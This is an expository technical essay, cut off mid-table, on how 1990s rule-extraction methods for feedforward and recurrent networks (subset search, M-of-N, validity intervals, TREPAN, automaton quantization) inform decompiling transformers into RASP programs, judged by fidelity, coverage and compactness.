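# What rule extraction from neural networks predicts for decompiling transformers into programs

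## Rules, programs and how an extraction is judged

Rule extraction produces a symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes. The description may be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree (a chain of simple tests where each answer determines the next) or a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as symbols arrive). Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems with a neural network as their knowledge base and needed a way to explain their inferences. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on feedforward networks, a common type. The first method dates from 1988, many more followed in the 1990s, and interest then declined before recently returning.

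Decompiling a network means producing a program from its weights. The term comes from software, where a decompiler turns binary code back into something like source code. The comparison with neural networks predates the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, described rule extraction as a way of partly or completely "decompiling" a network. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a 2021 report from the AI company Anthropic was the first to explicitly define mechanistic interpretability, describing it as reverse engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might reverse engineer a binary into readable code.

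Rule extraction is relevant to decompiling transformers because its researchers repeatedly struggled to produce descriptions that were at once faithful to the network, valid across its inputs and short. Looking back, Diederich called large numbers of rules with many conditions an inherent problem of the field, and judged that such rule sets offered little or no explanation.

### Feedforward networks, recurrent networks and transformers

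In a feedforward network, numbers flow one way, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each unit after the input layer multiplies the values a₁ … aₙ that reach it by its weights, adds a constant θ called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function g:

activation = g(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + θ)

The function g may be a hard threshold, which outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise, or a smooth curve that approximates one. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights and biases in small steps that reduce the network's error on examples.

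Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to translate by hand. It has five Boolean inputs, x₁ to x₅, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, a bias of −9 and a single threshold output y. Three rules describe it exactly:

- y if x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- y if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅
- y if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅

For the second rule, the weights of x₁ and x₂ plus the bias give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero. When x₅ is false, no other input can lower the total, so the output is 1 whatever x₃ and x₄ are. Without the condition on x₅, the total can fall to −3, so the rule would be false for some inputs. Craven points out that any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes has an exact finite rule set of this kind, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. The rule set may still be large.

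Craven's example has no hidden units, the units between input and output, so it can draw only a linear boundary between its classes. Hidden units let a network respond to combinations of features, but they also make it hard to interpret. A concept that makes sense to a person may correspond to a pattern across many hidden units, while each hidden unit contributes to several concepts.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. The values of its hidden units after one item feed back in with the next, so they act as a memory, or state. This makes a finite automaton the natural way to describe the network. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) observed that transformers had no such familiar counterpart, and designed a programming language to provide one.

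A transformer works on the whole sequence in parallel. Its input is a row of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Each position holds a vector that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the row. Every layer adds its results to that vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it:

- An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a score for every position it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function) and takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions.
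- An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately.

Layer normalization, or layer norm, rescales the vector at each position to a standard spread. The rescaling depends on every entry of the vector, so it is awkward to treat the entries as separate variables in a program.

### A transformer program in RASP

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Every RASP value is either a sequence as long as the input or a square true-false table that records which positions draw on which. The input provides two sequences, `tokens` and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and programs compute other values from these with three kinds of operation. `select` compares each entry of one sequence with each entry of another to produce a true-false table. `aggregate` uses the table to average another sequence over the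 selected positions. Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there.

The following program counts how often each token occurs in a sequence that begins with a neutral marker, #.

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
share = aggregate(same, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
count = 1/share - 1
```

On the five-token input # a b a a it runs as follows.

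| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | # | a | b | a | a |
| Positions selected by `same` | 0 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 |
| `share` | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| `count` | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For each position, the first line selects the marker and all positions with the same token. The second line averages, over the selected positions, a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. An "a" selects four positions, one of them the marker, so the average is 1/4. The third line is element-wise and turns 1/4 into 3, the number of "a"s. The program goes through a fraction because attention can only average, not sum. The marker fixes the numerator at 1, so the denominator is one more than the count. RASP provides this calculation as a single operation, `selector_width`.

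The correspondence between RASP programs and transformers is loose but useful. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler from RASP programs to transformer weights. It matches RASP's sequences to the state of the residual stream, its element-wise operations to MLP layers and each select-aggregate pair to an attention head. The counting program therefore needs one layer with one head. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of that size on the task, the best of four reached 100% test accuracy, and its attention pattern strongly resembled the program's.

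On other tasks, the trained transformers did not fully match the program. For reversing a sequence, one of the two trained heads matched it, while the other seemed to compute the sequence's length by a different method. For sorting, the RASP program needs two layers, yet transformers with a single layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each symbol of a small alphabet occurred. So a correct program for a task may be a wrong description of a network that performs the task. Extraction has to start from the network, which is harder than writing a program for the task.

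RASP also idealizes transformers. Its tables either select a position or don't, and its averages weight all selected positions equally, whereas softmax weights vary continuously. Weiss and colleagues' most efficient solution to one of their bracket-matching tasks needed an extra operation that selects the best match. The original language describes transformers in which every position can draw on every other. Most language models let a position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a causal version of RASP for them. A later dialect, D-RASP, has softmax attention and serves as a target for decompiling transformers trained in the ordinary way.

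RASP places no real restriction on element-wise operations, since a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function. One line of RASP can therefore represent a simple subtraction or an enormous lookup table, and counting lines does not distinguish between them.

### The taxonomy of 1995

Most later surveys follow the scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). It compares methods by the kind of rules they produce, their use of the network's internals, their dependence on a particular architecture or training regime, the quality of their rules and their computational cost. Sorting methods by their use of the internals became standard.

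A decompositional method builds its description from the network's weights and internal units. It usually finds rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combines them by substitution. In an example from Craven, one hidden unit is on when x₁ and x₂ are true, a second when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and a third when x₅ is true. The output is on when any of the three is on. Substitution gives a rule set in terms of the inputs alone: y if x₁ and x₂, or if x₂ and x₃ and x₄, or if x₅. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues state, the procedure assumes that hidden units in the trained network take discrete values, in effect on or off. If a unit often takes intermediate values, its local rule is only approximate, and the error carries over into every rule built on it.

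A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns a description of it from its outputs on queried inputs. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows a decision tree this way. Such a method can work on any classifier that can be queried, including ones that are not neural networks. The resulting tree describes only behavior, so two networks with the same outputs but quite different internals would get the same tree.

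Mixed methods, which the survey calls eclectic, use some information from inside the network and learn the rest from examples. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* summarizes DEDEC, which uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance and then runs an ordinary rule learner on the important ones. Automata extracted from recurrent networks fitted none of these classes well, because they are not built by combining rules for individual units. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the survey's scheme to include them.

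For quality the survey set four criteria: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. The first two are easy to confuse. Let X be a set of test inputs, N(x) the network's output on input x, R(x) the output of the extracted description and h(x) the correct answer. In the form that Zhou gives them, up to notation:

fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

Here P is the share of inputs in X for which the inequality holds. Fidelity measures how well the description matches the network, and accuracy measures how well it matches the truth. A description with high fidelity is about as accurate as the network. If rules differ from the network on 2% of inputs, their accuracy is within two percentage points of the network's. But similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. A network and a rule set that each get 90% of a yes-or-no task right can disagree on up to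 20% of inputs if they make mistakes on different inputs.

For sequences, agreement can be scored at each position separately or only when the whole output matches. If a program agrees with a transformer at 99% of positions and the mismatches are independent, it would reproduce the full output for only about 37% of 100-token sequences.

Extracted rules are consistent if different training sessions yield rules that classify the test inputs the same way. This is an odd criterion for a faithful description, because two training runs can produce networks that compute different things, and consistent rules would then be wrong about at least one of them.

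Comprehensibility is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. This is better called compactness, the size of the description in rules, tree nodes, states, symbols or lines of code. Compactness can be measured, but it is a fairly weak stand-in for understanding. For example, Diederich extracted seven rules with 17 conditions in total from a support vector machine (a different kind of opaque classifier) that had learned to recognize a journalist's articles. One rule attributes an article to the journalist if the word stem "market" is rare enough and "number" is frequent enough, which is short but conveys almost nothing about how the journalist writes.

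### Coverage, and an example with eight inputs

Fidelity and compactness mean little without knowing what a description is supposed to cover, and coverage has two senses.

Input coverage is the range of inputs over which a description applies and stays faithful. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a version of it called completeness, which is the share of input examples that the rules cover.

Model coverage is the share of networks or tasks for which a method yields a usable description. A method can have high average fidelity on the networks where it works and still fail on most others. Craven had coverage in mind when he asked that extraction methods scale to large networks and require neither a special architecture nor special training. Many methods did not meet that standard. According to Duch's overview, RuleNet works only with discrete features and an architecture built for mapping strings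 to strings, and RULEX needs a network of special units that each respond to a limited region of the input.

Craven's five-input network shows how the first three quantities trade off against each other. If x₁ is held true and x₄ is ignored because its weight is zero, three inputs remain, with eight possible combinations. The output is 1 when 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ − 3 is above zero.

| x₂ | x₃ | x₅ | Total | Network | Short rule "y if x₂" |
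|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact description now has three rules of two conditions each: x₂ and x₃; x₂ and not x₅; x₃ and not x₅. Without the last rule, the description is wrong on one of the eight inputs, for a fidelity of 7/8. With only the condition x₂, it is wrong on two, for a fidelity of 6/8.

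Restricting the inputs restores the rule's fidelity. Whenever x₃ and x₅ are equal, their contributions of +4 and −4 cancel and only x₂ matters, so the one-condition rule is exact on those four inputs, which are half the original range. This restriction is harmless if stated, but it misleads when the choice of test set introduces it unannounced. If 95% of the test inputs had x₃ equal to x₅ and the rest were spread evenly over the other four combinations, the one-condition rule would score 97.5% while still being wrong on a quarter of the possible inputs.

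An m-of-n rule, which holds when at least m of n listed conditions are true, can also shorten the description, without reducing fidelity or coverage. The network's output is 1 exactly when at least two of the three conditions x₂, x₃ and not x₅ hold, so one m-of-n rule replaces the three rules. The first description was long partly because its rule language had no way to express "at least two".

The example also shows why accuracy can mislead. Suppose the correct answer were x₂ and the network had learned it imperfectly. The short rule would then be 100% accurate, compared with the network's 75%, but its fidelity would still be only 75%. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, because wherever the network errs, a rule must either copy the mistake or disagree with the network. Zhou's solution was to ignore fidelity when the goal is a good, readable classifier and the network is a means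 of getting one, and to ignore accuracy when the goal is to understand how the network works. In the second case, rules that outperform the network should even raise suspicion. Decompiling a transformer to find out what it computes serves the second goal, so it should be judged by fidelity, although much of the older literature pursued both goals at once.

It is not obvious in advance which of the tensions between fidelity, coverage and compactness come from neural networks in general, and so carry over to transformers, and which came from the methods and networks of the 1990s. A network with n Boolean inputs has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and no description language gives every function on them a short description. But the researchers of the 1990s also worked with small networks, often using rule languages that suited them badly, while RASP at least has operations that resemble those of a transformer.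 Even so, Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

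## Extracting rules from feedforward networks

Craven's five-input network was easy to translate because it had a single unit. Most networks that people wanted to understand in the 1990s had hidden layers and sometimes hundreds of inputs, and their trained weights followed no obvious pattern. Subset search and M-of-N extraction translate each unit of such a network separately. Validity interval analysis uses the weights to prove rules about the network as a whole. TREPAN learns a decision tree from the network's outputs without using its weights.

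### Subset search

Subset search looks for sets of conditions that are enough to turn a unit on, whatever the remaining inputs do. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) described it as the state of the art and used it as the baseline for a new method. Subset search assumes that every hidden and output unit is either fully on or fully off, so each connection carries its whole weight or nothing. Since an input can then push a unit only in the direction of its weight's sign, the search considers positively weighted inputs only when they are true and negatively weighted ones only when they are false.

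On Craven's network, which has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, the search runs as follows.

1. **One condition.** The largest weight belongs to x₁, and 6 − 9 is below zero. Since x₁ alone can't turn the unit on, no other single condition can.
2. **Two conditions.** x₁ and x₂ bring the total to 1, but x₅ could still pull it down to −3. Every other pair fails too.
3. **Three conditions.** Adding either x₃ or "not x₅" to x₁ and x₂ keeps the total at 1 or above. The combination of x₁, x₃ and not x₅ also works. Without x₁, the total never rises above −1.
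4. **Larger sets.** Any larger set that works contains one of the three already found, so the search discards it.

This gives the three rules from the previous section. But a unit with many inputs has far too many subsets to try, so every implementation cut the search short. Saito and Nakano, who published an early version in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead. Their version produced 322 rules for one DNA task and 364 for another, and they noted that matching the network more closely generally required many more.

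### M-of-N extraction from networks built from rules

Many of these rules were variations on one another that a single m-of-n rule could replace. Towell and Shavlik therefore designed a method that looks for m-of-n rules directly. The method relies on how they had built their networks.

Towell and Shavlik used KBANN, an algorithm that turns a set of rules into a network. Each condition and conclusion becomes a unit, and extra units represent alternative rules for the same conclusion. Connections that express a rule get heavy weights, about 4 or −4 according to Craven. The remaining connections start near zero, so training can bring in inputs the rules overlooked. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* explains that, before training, the network responds to every input exactly as the rules do. Training then corrects the network, and extraction turns it back into rules.

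In their small example, a unit Z has seven inputs. A, C and F have weights near 6, while B, D, E and G have weights near 1. Z turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 10.9, which is a bias of −10.9 in the notation used earlier.

1. **Group similar weights.** The method merges the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. Here this leaves the three heavy weights and the four light ones.
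2. **Average.** Every weight takes the average value of its group, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. **Eliminate.** The four light weights add at most 4.4. With one heavy input on, the sum reaches at most 10.5, which is too low. Two heavy inputs reach 12.2 without help. The light weights never make a difference, so the method drops them. In less clear cases, it drops any group that no training example needs.
4. **Re-optimise the biases.** The earlier steps may have changed when units turn on. The method freezes the weights, makes the units behave more like hard thresholds and retrains only the biases.
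5. **Write the rule.** Z is on if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) exceeds 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** Z is on if at least 2 of {A, C, F} are true.

The last step leaves a rule's weighted sum as it is if removing the weights would take more than five new rules. Towell and Shavlik printed the rules from one network trained to recognize promoters, the short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. Five of the eight rules for the two binding sites still contain weights and thresholds. They called the result "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the 3,000 connections it came from. Rules that keep their weights are arguably closer to a pruned copy of the network than to a translation.

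They tested the method on promoters and on splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that a cell keeps and those it removes when making a protein. The extracted rules agreed with the network on 99% of training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for rules from subset search. (The 99% is probably slightly high, because their breakdown implies at most 98%.) On examples the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions.

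Towell and Shavlik also checked whether the method could recover known rules. They used the MONKS problems, artificial classification tasks with published solutions. They corrupted the correct rules, built a network from each corrupted version, trained it and extracted rules. On the first problem, the method returned the original rules for four of the five corruptions. On the second, it found the correct rules whenever the network learned the concept. But building a network from rules, which made extraction easier, could make learning harder. Seven of the 15 corruptions of the second problem's rules left the network unable to learn even its training data, while an ordinary network with random starting weights could learn that problem reliably from 47% of the examples.

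The method assumes that the trained network's units are nearly on or nearly off, and that training does not change their meaning much. The second assumption lets an extracted rule keep a name such as "minus-35 region" from the original rules, and Towell and Shavlik found that this assumption usually held for KBANN networks. They described rule extraction from arbitrarily configured networks as extremely difficult, and in the earlier paper they limited their method to KBANN networks because randomly configured ones violate its assumptions.

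Craven later showed that this limit was not absolute by applying M-of-N extraction to ordinary networks, which he trained with a penalty that pulls weights into clusters. Fidelity on test examples was 89.3% for a larger promoter data set and 91.5% for NETtalk, a task that here meant predicting the stress of letters in English words. Without the penalty, the promoter results were essentially the same, and the NETtalk rules were just as accurate but had about 108 more conditions. With or without it, the NETtalk rules were long, with over 600 conditions spread across 17 or 18 rules. M-of-N extraction could therefore produce fairly faithful rules from ordinary networks, but not always readable ones. Some of the length may come from English spelling rather than the type of network, but Craven had no KBANN network for the same task to compare.

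### Proving rules with validity intervals

If a hidden unit often takes intermediate values, neither subset search nor M-of-N extraction describes it exactly. Thrun avoided this problem in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* by testing rules against the whole network. The rules have the form "if every input lies within a given range, the class is C".

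A validity interval is a range that a unit's activation has to stay within. To test a rule, the method assumes that the rule is false. It confines the inputs to the ranges in the rule, confines the output to the values that mean "not C", and looks for a contradiction:

1. It converts each unit's range of activations into a range for the weighted sum that produces them. This is possible because the activation function always rises with the sum.
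2. The sum depends linearly on the activations in the layer below. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest and lowest values of a linear expression under linear constraints, can therefore tighten the ranges.
3. The method works forward from the inputs and backward from the outputs, and repeats the process. Ranges can only shrink or stay the same.
4. If the ranges become inconsistent, no input covered by the rule can produce the wrong class, so the method has proved the rule.

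In Craven's network, the total lies between 1 and 5 when x₁ and x₂ are on and x₅ is off. If y were off, the total would have to be zero or less, which is a contradiction, so the rule "y if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅" holds. Without "not x₅", the total can lie anywhere from −3 to 5, so y can be off without contradiction.

Every rule the method accepts is correct for the network. In a network with several layers, however, it misses some correct rules, because it handles each layer of weights separately and can leave ranges wider than the true ones. Failing to find a contradiction therefore doesn't show that a rule is false.

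To find rules worth testing, Thrun started from a single input and widened the ranges around it as long as the rule could still be proved. He tried this on a network trained to predict a robot arm's position from its joint angles. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule had only two conditions, a second joint angle of at most 90.5° and a third of at most 27.3°. It covered 17.1% of all configurations, but coverage grew slowly.

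| Rules extracted | Share of joint configurations covered |
|---|---|
| First 10 | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half the space on average, which seems inconsistent with these figures.) The early rules covered the easy regions far from the boundary between safe and unsafe. Because that boundary is curved and each rule describes a box, no finite number of rules can cover the space completely.

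Validity interval analysis thus achieved perfect fidelity wherever its rules applied, but sacrificed compactness and input coverage. It also assumed much less about the network, essentially only that its activation functions are continuous and always increasing. Yet Thrun remarked that "Neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that any technique would turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both accurate and compact.

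### TREPAN: learning a tree from the network's answers

TREPAN aims only to approximate the network. It uses the network as an oracle, which it can query on as many inputs as it needs. This solves a problem with ordinary decision-tree learning, where each split divides the data, so decisions near the bottom of the tree rest on few examples. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before every split, generating new inputs where the training data ran out.

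1. **Label the data.** The network classifies all the training examples. TREPAN uses these answers even where they are wrong.
2. **Pick a node to expand.** For each node n at the edge of the tree, TREPAN estimates the share of inputs that reach it and the tree's fidelity on them. It expands the node with the highest value of

   f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

3. **Generate inputs.** TREPAN draws values for each feature from their distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. The network classifies the results.
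4. **Choose a split.** TREPAN finds the best test on a single feature, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. It can keep the threshold or raise it by one, so "2 of {a, b}" may become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".
5. **Stop.** A node becomes final when nearly all the inputs that reach it very probably belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing when it reaches a set number of internal nodes, the nodes that contain tests.

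The formula in step 2 measures how much of the disagreement between tree and network a node accounts for. A node that receives 40% of inputs at 90% fidelity scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% of inputs at 70% fidelity scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it later, although the tree describes its inputs less well. The scores of all the leaves add up to the share of inputs on which tree and network disagree. TREPAN therefore expands the node with the most disagreements first and tends to reach rare inputs last.

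Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters, recognizing protein-coding DNA, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 hidden units. Trees could have at most 15 internal nodes. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm that tests one feature at a time, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n tests.

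| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

They measured size in internal nodes and in symbols, counting an ordinary test as one symbol and an m-of-n test as n.

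| Task | TREPAN nodes / symbols | C4.5 nodes / symbols | ID2-of-3 nodes / symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 / 20.8 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 15.7 / 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 / 23.8 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 12.6 / 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 / 36.0 | 155.0 / 155.0 | 66.0 / 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 / 20.8 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 19.2 / 77.3 |

TREPAN's most impressive result was on the protein-coding task, where its tree had 10 nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5, and was slightly more accurate. On the other tasks, its trees had fewer nodes than C4.5's but more symbols.

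TREPAN assumes only that the network takes a list of feature values as input and outputs a class. It also makes an assumption about the data, because it generates inputs by drawing features largely independently of one another. In Craven's later experiments on six tasks, removing the generated inputs clearly lowered fidelity on three but raised it considerably on a telephone-fault task. Features in that task depend on each other in known ways, and TREPAN's generator ignored most of those dependencies, so TREPAN queried the network on misleading cases.

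### Where the trees and networks disagree

The tree extracted from the protein-coding network had a fidelity of 92.4%, so it disagreed with the network on 7.6% of cases. The network itself was wrong less often, on 5.9% of cases.

The published figures also show roughly how many of the network's mistakes the tree copied. When the tree and the network disagree on a two-class task, exactly one of them is right. On protein coding, the tree was wrong on 8.6% of cases, 2.7 points more than the network. The 7.6% of cases where they disagreed therefore split into about 5.15% in which only the network was right and 2.45% in which only the tree was. Subtracting 5.15% from the tree's 8.6% leaves 3.45% of cases in which both were wrong, or 58% of the network's errors. The same calculation for the other tasks gives the last column below.

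| Task | Network wrong | Tree and network disagree | Network errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5% | 5.9% | 90% |
| Promoters | 9.4% | 14.3% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 5.9% | 7.6% | 58% |
| Voting | 7.8% | 4.1% | 83% |

The heart-disease and voting trees reproduced most of their networks' mistakes. The promoter tree reproduced fewer than half of its network's mistakes, and it disagreed with the network one and a half times as often as the network was wrong. Anyone using that tree to find where the network fails would miss most of the failures and wrongly flag 8.65% of the cases that the network gets right.

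It is also unclear how much of the fidelity came from querying the network, since two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree. On protein coding, the accuracies of C4.5 and the network imply that they agreed on between 84.4% and 96.2% of cases, although C4.5 never used the network. TREPAN's fidelity of 92.4% falls within that range. Craven and Shavlik did not report the fidelity of the trees learned directly from data, which would have shown how much querying the network added.

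Some disagreements, however, hardly matter. Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that controlled simulated elevators, which other researchers had trained without extraction in mind. A tree with just four internal nodes chose the same action as the network in about 90% of situations. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing as almost equally good.

### Extracted rules and rules learned directly from data

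Training a network and extracting rules from it is worthwhile, even with imperfect fidelity, if the rules are more accurate than those learned directly from the same data. TREPAN's trees were 1.1 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate than C4.5's and 0.5 to 7.2 points more accurate than ID2-of-3's. These differences were statistically significant except on the promoters dataset. TREPAN's trees were still 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks.

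M-of-N extraction had a more mixed record. On promoters, Towell and Shavlik's rules were significantly more accurate than those of three methods that work on rules and data directly, and about as accurate as the network. On splice junctions, their rules, the network and the two direct methods they could test did not differ significantly in accuracy. They suggested that m-of-n rules suit promoters particularly well, because promoter activity may require only that enough of several possible chemical bonds form. They also found that extraction sometimes improved on the network, probably by removing weak connections that had fitted accidents of the training data.

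These gains come partly from the choice of tasks. Craven says he picked tasks on which networks outperform trees, since extraction makes most sense there. In his later experiments, TREPAN was more accurate than C4.5 on all six tasks but lost to an improved version of ID2-of-3 on NETtalk.

Löfström and Johansson (2005) studied a broader selection of 27 public data sets in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*. They trained several kinds of model, mostly groups of neural networks, then fitted one decision tree to a model's predictions and another to the correct answers. Even with the best model each time, the tree fitted to predictions won most of the comparisons on only 10 of the 27 data sets, or 11 when the inputs were recoded in binary form. Both trees came from an ordinary tree learner, so this doesn't test TREPAN itself, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect extraction to beat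 direct learning in general.

### The cost of a size limit

Craven later reran TREPAN with a limit of 31 internal nodes instead of 15. Fidelity rose on all four original tasks, including from 85.7% to 89.1% on promoters and from 92.4% to 94.1% on protein coding. He had also changed the search and raised the minimum number of examples per split to 10,000, so the higher node limit may not explain all of the increase.

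The average number of nodes changed little, rising from 9.2 to 11.7 in the promoter trees and falling from 10.0 to 9.0 in the protein-coding trees. But the nodes themselves grew, and the average number of symbols rose from 23.8 to 105.5 on promoters and from 36.0 to 70.5 on protein coding. On promoters, 3.4 points of fidelity came with more than four times as many symbols, an increase barely visible in the node count.

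Craven also tracked fidelity as trees grew. On NETtalk it kept rising with size, so any limit on size reduced fidelity. But on promoters, a single m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees made of single-feature tests. For a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the Deutsche Mark, fidelity reached nearly 80% with the first node and then hardly improved. That network's predictions clustered around zero and crossed it many times, a pattern that a decision tree describes badly.

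### Predictions for transformers

Extraction should be easiest from transformers compiled from programs. A KBANN network starts with named units, clustered weights and a set of rules that it matches exactly. A compiled transformer has similar advantages and skips the training that could blur them. Extraction should be harder if the compiled transformer is then trained, and hardest if a transformer is trained from random weights. A decompiler's success on compiled transformers would therefore be weak evidence that it works on ordinary ones.

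Decompiled programs may suffer more from excessive length than from low fidelity. On ordinary networks, M-of-N extraction still matched about 90% of test cases, but the rules for NETtalk had hundreds of conditions. A decompiler could likewise return a fairly faithful program that is too long for anyone to read. RASP may reduce this problem, as m-of-n tests did for promoters, by expressing in one step what would take many steps in a less suitable language.

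Limiting a program's size should reduce its fidelity, especially on tasks with many special cases, such as English stress. If the method handles the most common disagreements first, as TREPAN does, the errors should fall mainly on rare inputs, which barely affect an average over typical test data. Limits on the number of lines may also be easy to satisfy without making the program simpler. TREPAN's trees kept roughly the same number of nodes while the tests inside them grew, and the element-wise operations in a short RASP program could grow in the same way.

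## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

Rule sets for feedforward networks only have to cover inputs of a fixed size. A recurrent network reads sequences of any length, and a transformer does too, up to a limit. No test set can include every sequence, so a description has to stay correct on sequences longer than any tested. Automaton extraction is therefore the closest precedent for decompiling transformers.

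A finite automaton begins in a start state and reads a string one symbol at a time, using a table to look up the next state from the current state and symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. The strings it accepts form its language, and a language is called regular if some finite automaton recognizes it.

The following automaton computes parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

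| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

On the string 1011, the automaton moves to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it accepts. These two states are enough for strings of any length. Recurrent networks can learn the task just as generally. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained networks on short strings and found that some of them could then handle strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

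### Dividing the state space into regions

After each symbol, the values of a recurrent network's N state units form a vector, which is a point in an N-dimensional space. In trained networks these points tend to form clusters. Giles and colleagues proposed in the early 1990s that the clusters correspond to the states of an automaton. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the resulting method, known as quantization:

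1. **Divide the space.** Split the range of each unit into q equal intervals. This gives qᴺ regions, or 6,561 for eight units and q = 3.
2. **Start.** The region that contains the network's initial vector becomes the start state. It is accepting if the network's output unit is above 0.5.
3. **Follow each symbol.** Feed the network every possible symbol and note which region it reaches. A new region becomes a new state, while a region already visited only adds a transition.
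4. **Keep the first vector.** Many vectors can fall in the same region. The method continues from whichever one reached it first.
5. **Stop** when every state has a transition for every symbol.
6. **Minimize.** Merge all states that no further input could tell apart.

In Omlin and Giles's worked example, the network has two state units and accepts strings without three consecutive 0s. With q = 3, the search reaches six of the nine regions. Minimization then reduces these to four states, the fewest that can recognize this language.

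The choice of q matters a great deal, as a toy network with a single state unit h shows. The unit starts at 0, each symbol x changes it to (h + x)/2, and the network accepts whenever h is above 2/3. Applying the six steps gives these automata:

| q | States after minimization | Fidelity on long random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 91.7% |
| 16 | 5 | 97.9% |
| 64 | 7 | 99.5% |
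| 3 | 3 | 100% |

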